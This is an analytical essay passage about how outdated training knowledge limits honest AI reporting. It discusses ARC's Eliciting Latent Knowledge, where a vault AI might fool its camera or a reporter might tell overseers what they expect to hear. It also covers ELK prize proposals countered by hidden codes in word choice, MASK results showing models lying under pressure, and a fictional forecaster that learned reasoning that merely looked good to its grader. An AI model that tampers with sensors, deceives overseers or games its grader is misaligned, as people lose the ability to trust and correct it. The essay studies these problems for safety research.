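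False memories seem to harm forecasts more than missing ones. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without search. For each forecast, they found the ten most similar past questions and checked what the model remembered about them. Forecast error would be about 0.20 higher if a model remembered the wrong outcome for all ten questions, and about 0.07 higher if it remembered nothing, than if it remembered the outcomes but got some details wrong. The study is observational, so sparse training data on a subject could be causing both the false memories and the bad forecasts.

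Current information improves models' forecasts considerably. Chandak and colleagues asked models to name an outcome, such as Ukraine's next prime minister, instead of giving a probability. News articles published at least a month before the event improved the models' accuracy by 9 to 18 per cent. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to forecast. Without research and special forecasting tools, the trained model never scored as well as the untrained model did with them.

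The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found that several AI systems were statistically on par with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. The leading system writes its own search queries and retrieves up-to-date information before forecasting.

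Mantic gives the example question of whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026. Its research agents would look for news of a military build-up in the Caribbean, statements by President Trump and reports on the Venezuelan economy. The version of ChatGPT that denied Maduro's capture had no such recent news in its stored knowledge.

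## An honest reporter attached to an out-of-date predictor

A drift probe reads one signal from a model, the chance that a fact has changed. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the first report from the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) look for a way to train an AI to answer people's questions with whatever it knows. This includes facts that the AI uses internally but never mentions, which they call latent knowledge. With such a method, people could ask an AI whether its plan would hurt anyone and get an honest answer, but that answer would still come from a model whose knowledge stops at some date.

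### The diamond vault

Christiano and colleagues use an imaginary building, the SmartVault, to explain the problem. The building protects a diamond with sensors and machinery that can work together in complicated ways to stop a robber. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI does. The AI's central part, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the system takes them. People rate some of these forecast videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose forecast that model rates highly.

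Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they have to judge by the video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, produces a video as reassuring as one in which the robber fails. More cameras would help for a while, but a system that searches for good-looking outcomes might find ways to fool them too. Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on the owner improving the sensors faster than the AI finds ways to fool them.

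They propose questioning the predictor instead. To forecast correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor has to account for the trick, so its internal calculation should contain, somewhere, the information that the diamond is gone. The reporter is an added component that reads this calculation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

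### Two reporters that look the same in training

People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as clumsy robberies in which the video shows everything. They have to hope it will be as honest in cases they cannot judge. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both answer every training question correctly.

One reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's internal picture into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the room. The other, the human simulator, reports what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. In easy cases the person is right, so the two reporters agree. When a sophisticated theft leaves the video looking normal, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the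 diamond is safe.

Much of *Eliciting latent knowledge* is a search for a training method that reliably produces the translator, set up as a game in which one side proposes a method and the other describes a case where it would fail. One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then record what really happened. A simulator would still pass that test if it reasoned more thoroughly than any human observer. Another proposal is to favour reporters that use little computation, but translating a very detailed predictor could take more computation than imitating a person.

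The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, and paid out $274,000. It sorted most of the proposals into families and found a possible counterexample to each family. For example, some contestants wanted to reward a reporter whose answers helped another AI with its work, but a dishonest reporter could help by hiding a code in its choice of words. All these proposals concern how the reporter reads the predictor, and none would give the predictor newer information, since the contest did not ask for that.

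### What counts as success

A solution has to leave the model about as fast and about as good at prediction as before. The main condition concerns its answers. Given a question Q, the model must produce an answer A that it "does not unambiguously 'know' is worse than another answer A′". The reporter therefore fails only if two things are true:

- some other answer A′ is better than A, and
- the model unambiguously knows that it is better.

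A false answer on a subject the model knows nothing about meets the condition.

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list signs that together make a strong case that a model knows the answer to a question. The question is about something definite in the world, with effects that people roughly understand, and the model understands the words in the question. That thing also affects how well the model scores in training. Some feature of the model's internal calculation tracks it, and this tracking improves the model's predictions.

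In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", ARC accepts that an honest reporter, which it calls the direct translator, will answer incorrectly if a human operator thinks of a trick that also fools the AI. A commenter on ARC's announcement of the report went further, arguing that if a predictor's internal state is the same for a real diamond and a simulated one, it contains no latent knowledge of the difference to elicit.

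Christiano and colleagues remark, when setting up their test cases, that almost no ordinary fact, such as who is president in 2024, is likely to affect whether a training method works. That is reasonable for a method of getting honest answers, but the safety of a particular plan can easily depend on such a fact.

### Gas in an occupied shaft

This addition to the vault story does not come from Christiano and colleagues. Suppose the vault can stop a robber by filling the room with a gas that causes drowsiness. A few minutes of exposure does no lasting harm. The system then pumps the gas into an old shaft, where it lingers for hours. The shaft was empty throughout the predictor's training, but builders have since opened it into an office where six people work. The vault has no camera there.

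A robber breaks in, and the system considers using the gas. The predictor correctly forecasts that the robber will fall asleep and the diamond will stay on its pedestal. The owner asks whether anyone will be hurt. The direct translator examines the predictor's picture, which shows a drowsy robber and nobody in the shaft, and answers no.

The right answer is yes, but nothing in the predictor's calculation tracks who is in the shaft. Nobody was ever there during training, so tracking occupants would not have improved any forecast. The reporter fully meets the success condition, but the gas still reaches the office.

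The human simulator, the reporter that Christiano and colleagues are trying to avoid, might do better here. If the owner knows about the office and can tell from the actions where the gas will go, a simulator with an up-to-date model of the owner would answer yes.

If people label recent cases correctly, they will mark the honest answer wrong whenever the predictor is out of date, which rewards the simulator during training. Christiano and colleagues discuss the same effect when people's labels are mistaken. They estimate that if an honest reporter takes 10,000 examples to train, it can tolerate only an error rate well below one in 10,000. Conflicts between correct labels and honest but outdated answers could easily be more common than that. Trainers could avoid these conflicts by using only examples from the period that the predictor's training data covers.

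### Forty background facts

A real plan would depend on many facts like the empty shaft, such as which doors are fire exits, which pipes are still connected and who has moved in next door. Suppose there are 40, each with a 1 per cent chance of having changed since training, and that they change independently. The chance that none has changed is 0.99 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 67 per cent, so

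P(at least one has changed) = 1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33 per cent

These facts are very stable. If training ended a year ago, a 1 per cent chance that a fact has changed means it changes about once a century. After two years, the risk that at least one of them has changed is 55 per cent.

Real changes are rarely independent, since one renovation can alter the shaft, the wiring and the locks together. If all 40 facts the plan relied on always changed together, the chance of any change would be only 1 per cent, but a change would make all of them wrong at once.

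A predictor that allows for the time since its training includes this risk in its predictions, and an honest reporter can pass it on. If asked, the reporter would say there is a 33 per cent chance that something the plan relies on has changed, and a 1 per cent chance that there are now people in the shaft. Most owners would send someone to look before accepting a 1 per cent chance of gassing an office, so honesty could prevent the accident even though the predictor is out of date.

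If the predictor instead treats the present as the day its training ended, much as Gemini 3 took 2025 for 2024, it puts each of the 40 chances at zero, and the honest answer to both questions is zero. If it assumes that three months have passed when a year has, it will report a risk of about 10 per cent rather than the true 33 per cent.

Acting on the warning also takes time. Nearly every plan relies on at least one fact that has a 1 per cent chance of being out of date, so the owner would have something to check before nearly every action, possibly while a robber is already in the building.

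### From honest answers to safe plans

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that honest answers to plain questions would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, they argue, people can leave the harder questions to their future selves. Applied to the vault, an argument from honesty to safety needs roughly these steps:

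1. Before the system acts, people ask the reporter about every serious harm they would object to.
2. The reporter never gives an answer that the predictor unambiguously knows to be worse than another.
3. If a plan would cause such a harm, the predictor knows that it would.
4. The reporter therefore reveals every such harm.
5. People reject any plan with a harm that the reporter has revealed.
6. No plan that goes ahead causes such a harm.

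Solving the latent-knowledge problem would make the reporter honest about what the predictor knows, but a predictor with outdated knowledge does not know about every serious harm. The gas plan passes every check because the owner asked the right question and the reporter answered honestly from the predictor's outdated knowledge.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* comes closest to defending the assumption in its discussion of tampering. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor could not have forecast the footage accurately if it did not know about the tampering. This inference holds only if the forecast is accurate and the predictor would have got it wrong without that knowledge.

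The gas plan fails one condition or the other, depending on where the cameras are. If there were a camera in the office, the predictor would wrongly forecast footage of an empty shaft. Without one, its forecast of the diamond room is accurate, but it would be equally accurate no matter who was in the shaft, so its accuracy is no evidence that the predictor knows about the people there.

Even a predictor that finished training yesterday can lack facts about places its cameras don't cover, but its background assumptions were at least true recently. More of those assumptions become false each month. Meanwhile, the reporter builds up a record of honest answers, which may lead people to check less.

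The owner can partly repair the argument by asking about means as well as results. The reporter will then answer that the gas will go into the shaft and that the shaft is empty. Anyone who has visited the office will recognise the second answer as false. An honest reporter is therefore useful even with an outdated predictor, because it reveals the outdated belief to people who know better, whereas a dishonest one might conceal where the gas was going.

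This works only if someone thinks to ask about the shaft, which is one fact among 40. Some plans may also rely on mechanisms that people do not understand well enough to ask about. Christiano and colleagues deliberately exclude such mechanisms from their goal, which covers only questions that already make sense to the person asking.

### What the cameras show afterwards

Tampering and outdated knowledge can both lead to a harm that people did not expect, but they leave different evidence.

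| Case | Forecast of the footage | Honest answer beforehand | Footage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan that fools the camera | Accurate | The diamond will be gone | Looks normal, as forecast |
| Gas enters an office with a camera | Wrong | Nobody will be hurt | Contradicts the forecast |
| Gas enters an office without a camera | Accurate | Nobody will be hurt | Looks normal, as forecast |

Honest reporting is most valuable against tampering because the model has planned the deception. According to a reply in the discussion of ARC's announcement, the model knows about the corrupted sensors in the sense that it caused the corruption and reasoned about it along the way. The model has done no such reasoning about the office.

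If there is a camera in the office, the failed forecast clearly shows that something has changed. This comes too late for the people who breathed the gas, but the owner can stop the system and retrain the predictor. Without a camera, the predictor's score stays perfect. Further training on the vault's own footage would not correct the error, and the system would use the shaft again at the next break-in.

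A harm that takes a long time to appear can be as hard to detect as one that no camera records. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting*, a fictional account of an AI project, describes a model that was trained against real outcomes only when they arrived within about a month. For longer forecasts, another model graded the answers immediately, so the forecaster learned to write reasoning that looked good. If the gas caused an illness that took a year to appear, this kind of training would never teach the model to connect the illness with the plan.

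### Mistakes, misalignment and deception

A defender of the proposal can reply that the gas accident is the wrong kind of failure to hold against it. On one common definition, an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Such an AI may still miss a bad side effect because it does not know everything about the world. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach. They call it misalignment when an AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and a mistake when the AI did not know its outputs would cause the harm. In their example of a mistake, which closely resembles the vault case, an AI running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that it needs maintenance, and causes a power cut.

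The gas accident is a mistake by this definition, and the label is useful because it points to different remedies. A current floor plan would have helped the people in the office, whereas a more honest reporter would not have.

Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because they expect mistakes to cause far fewer catastrophes than misuse or misalignment. No adversary is involved, so ordinary safety engineering should work as well as it does for human error. Their four remedies would help the vault to different degrees. Making the AI more capable does little if the newer version has the same outdated knowledge, as several generations of Claude may have had. Trying the plan in a few buildings first would reveal the problem only if one of them had an office in its shaft. Keeping the AI away from extreme stakes would limit the damage. A shield, a separate check that an action is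 safe, would help most. A sensor that blocks the vent whenever someone is in the shaft would work even if the predictor was wrong.

The comparison with human error is too optimistic in one respect, because people learn different things at different times and so make different mistakes, while every copy of a model has the same outdated beliefs. Suppose researchers discover after the cutoff that the gas damages the lungs even in small doses. Some human guards would hear about the discovery and stop using the gas, but every vault that runs the same predictor would go on using it until someone updated the system.

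Another reply is that outdated beliefs involve no attempt to deceive anyone. A tampering plan is rated highly because it fools people, so the search tends to find such plans and will find better ones as it becomes more powerful. But the search does not favor plans because they harm office workers.

However, some errors affect the search more than others. Suppose the predictor mistakes some empty shafts for occupied ones and some occupied shafts for empty ones. The system avoids the shafts it believes are occupied, so errors about those do almost no harm. It chooses among the shafts it believes are empty, and some of those have people in them. Even if the errors are random, the system acts mainly on those that make a plan look safer than it is. The more plans it considers, the more likely it is that one of them looks best because of an outdated fact.

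The most practical reply is that the owner can keep the predictor current. The predictor already receives live footage, so it has recent evidence about everything the cameras cover. The owner could also put sensors in the shaft, supply new building plans or retrain the predictor regularly. Monthly retraining would reduce the risk in the 40-fact example from 33 per cent to at most about 3 per cent, if the new data covered all 40 facts.

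Updating has its own difficulties. The building plans may also be out of date, like the old guidelines and legal memos that misled models with retrieval. And because the reporter learned to read one particular predictor, it may misread that predictor if retraining changes how it represents the building. People would therefore have to test the reporter again after each update and perhaps retrain it.

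### A test that separates lying from being wrong

Anthropic uses a test called MASK to check whether its models lie under pressure, which requires researchers to infer a model's beliefs from its answers. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built the test from 1,500 examples, each about a fact with a known answer, such as the American poverty rate in 2020. The model first gets a task that pressures it to misstate the fact, such as in a press statement. The researchers then ask it about the fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If these answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts that belief counts as a lie.

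Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose results they list, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). The automatic grading agreed with human labels on 86 per cent of 150 sampled examples, so small differences between models mean little.

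Developers can also raise honesty without adding knowledge. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B while it answered raised its honesty score on MASK from 54 to 81 per cent. Recent models often score well without such adjustments. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's test results, lists scores of 95 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview and 90 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

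A model can score high on honesty and still handle time poorly. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88 per cent for honesty, far above the other models in the comparison. The same model kept answering Pęzik and colleagues' questions about events it had almost no information on.

The design of MASK helps explain how both results are possible. Where they could, Ren and colleagues set the examples in years that the models' training data covered. They also avoided prompts that claimed new evidence, because a model might then reasonably change its belief. These choices make lies easier to identify, but they leave out the period in which stored knowledge goes out of date.

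MASK also misses some lies because it checks only one fact per example, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out. One example checks only whether a church's staff know about rodents in the building, so a lie about anything else in the conversation does not count. When another AI judged whole conversations, it often found lies in ones that MASK had labelled honest. This matters less for comparing models, which is MASK's main purpose.

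### Answer keys that have aged

Tests of a model's accuracy rely on answer keys, which go out of date just as models do. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five widely used tests of factual knowledge. They picked out the questions whose answers can change, looked up the current answers online, and compared them with the keys as of July 2025. One key still listed China as the world's most populous country, though India had overtaken it.

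They also counted how often a model gave the current answer and lost the point. For N questions that can change, with ŷ(i) the model's answer to question i, y(i) the answer in the key and y*(i) the current one, this misleading rate is

M = (1/N) × Σ 1[ŷ(i) = y*(i) and ŷ(i) ≠ y(i)]

The percentages below cover only questions whose answers can change.

| Test | Released | Key out of date | Llama 3.1 8B current but marked wrong | GPT-4o mini current but marked wrong |
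|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 37% | 12% | 20% |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 64% | 8% | 17% |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24% | 11% | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 37% | 9% | 23% |
| SelfAware | July 2023 | 28% | 14% | 22% |

The figures for GPT-4o mini are probably too high. If they were right, the model would have known the current answer to almost every question in Natural Questions with an outdated key, which is hard to believe because it was released a year before the comparison. Jiang and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to extract the current answers from Wikipedia pages, so its answers may sometimes have matched its own reading of a page. In a sample checked by people, about 10 per cent of the extracted answers did not match the evidence that the search had found, so the share of outdated keys is also uncertain. That share does not rise steadily with the age of the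 test.

Even the lower figures for Llama are large enough to distort a comparison between models. The obsolete lung cancer test distorted such a comparison when Huang and colleagues updated their model.

The vault's reporter would have the same problem. If the owner tests it against a floor plan from before the building work, "nobody will be hurt" counts as correct, and a reporter that mentions the people in the office gets a lower score.
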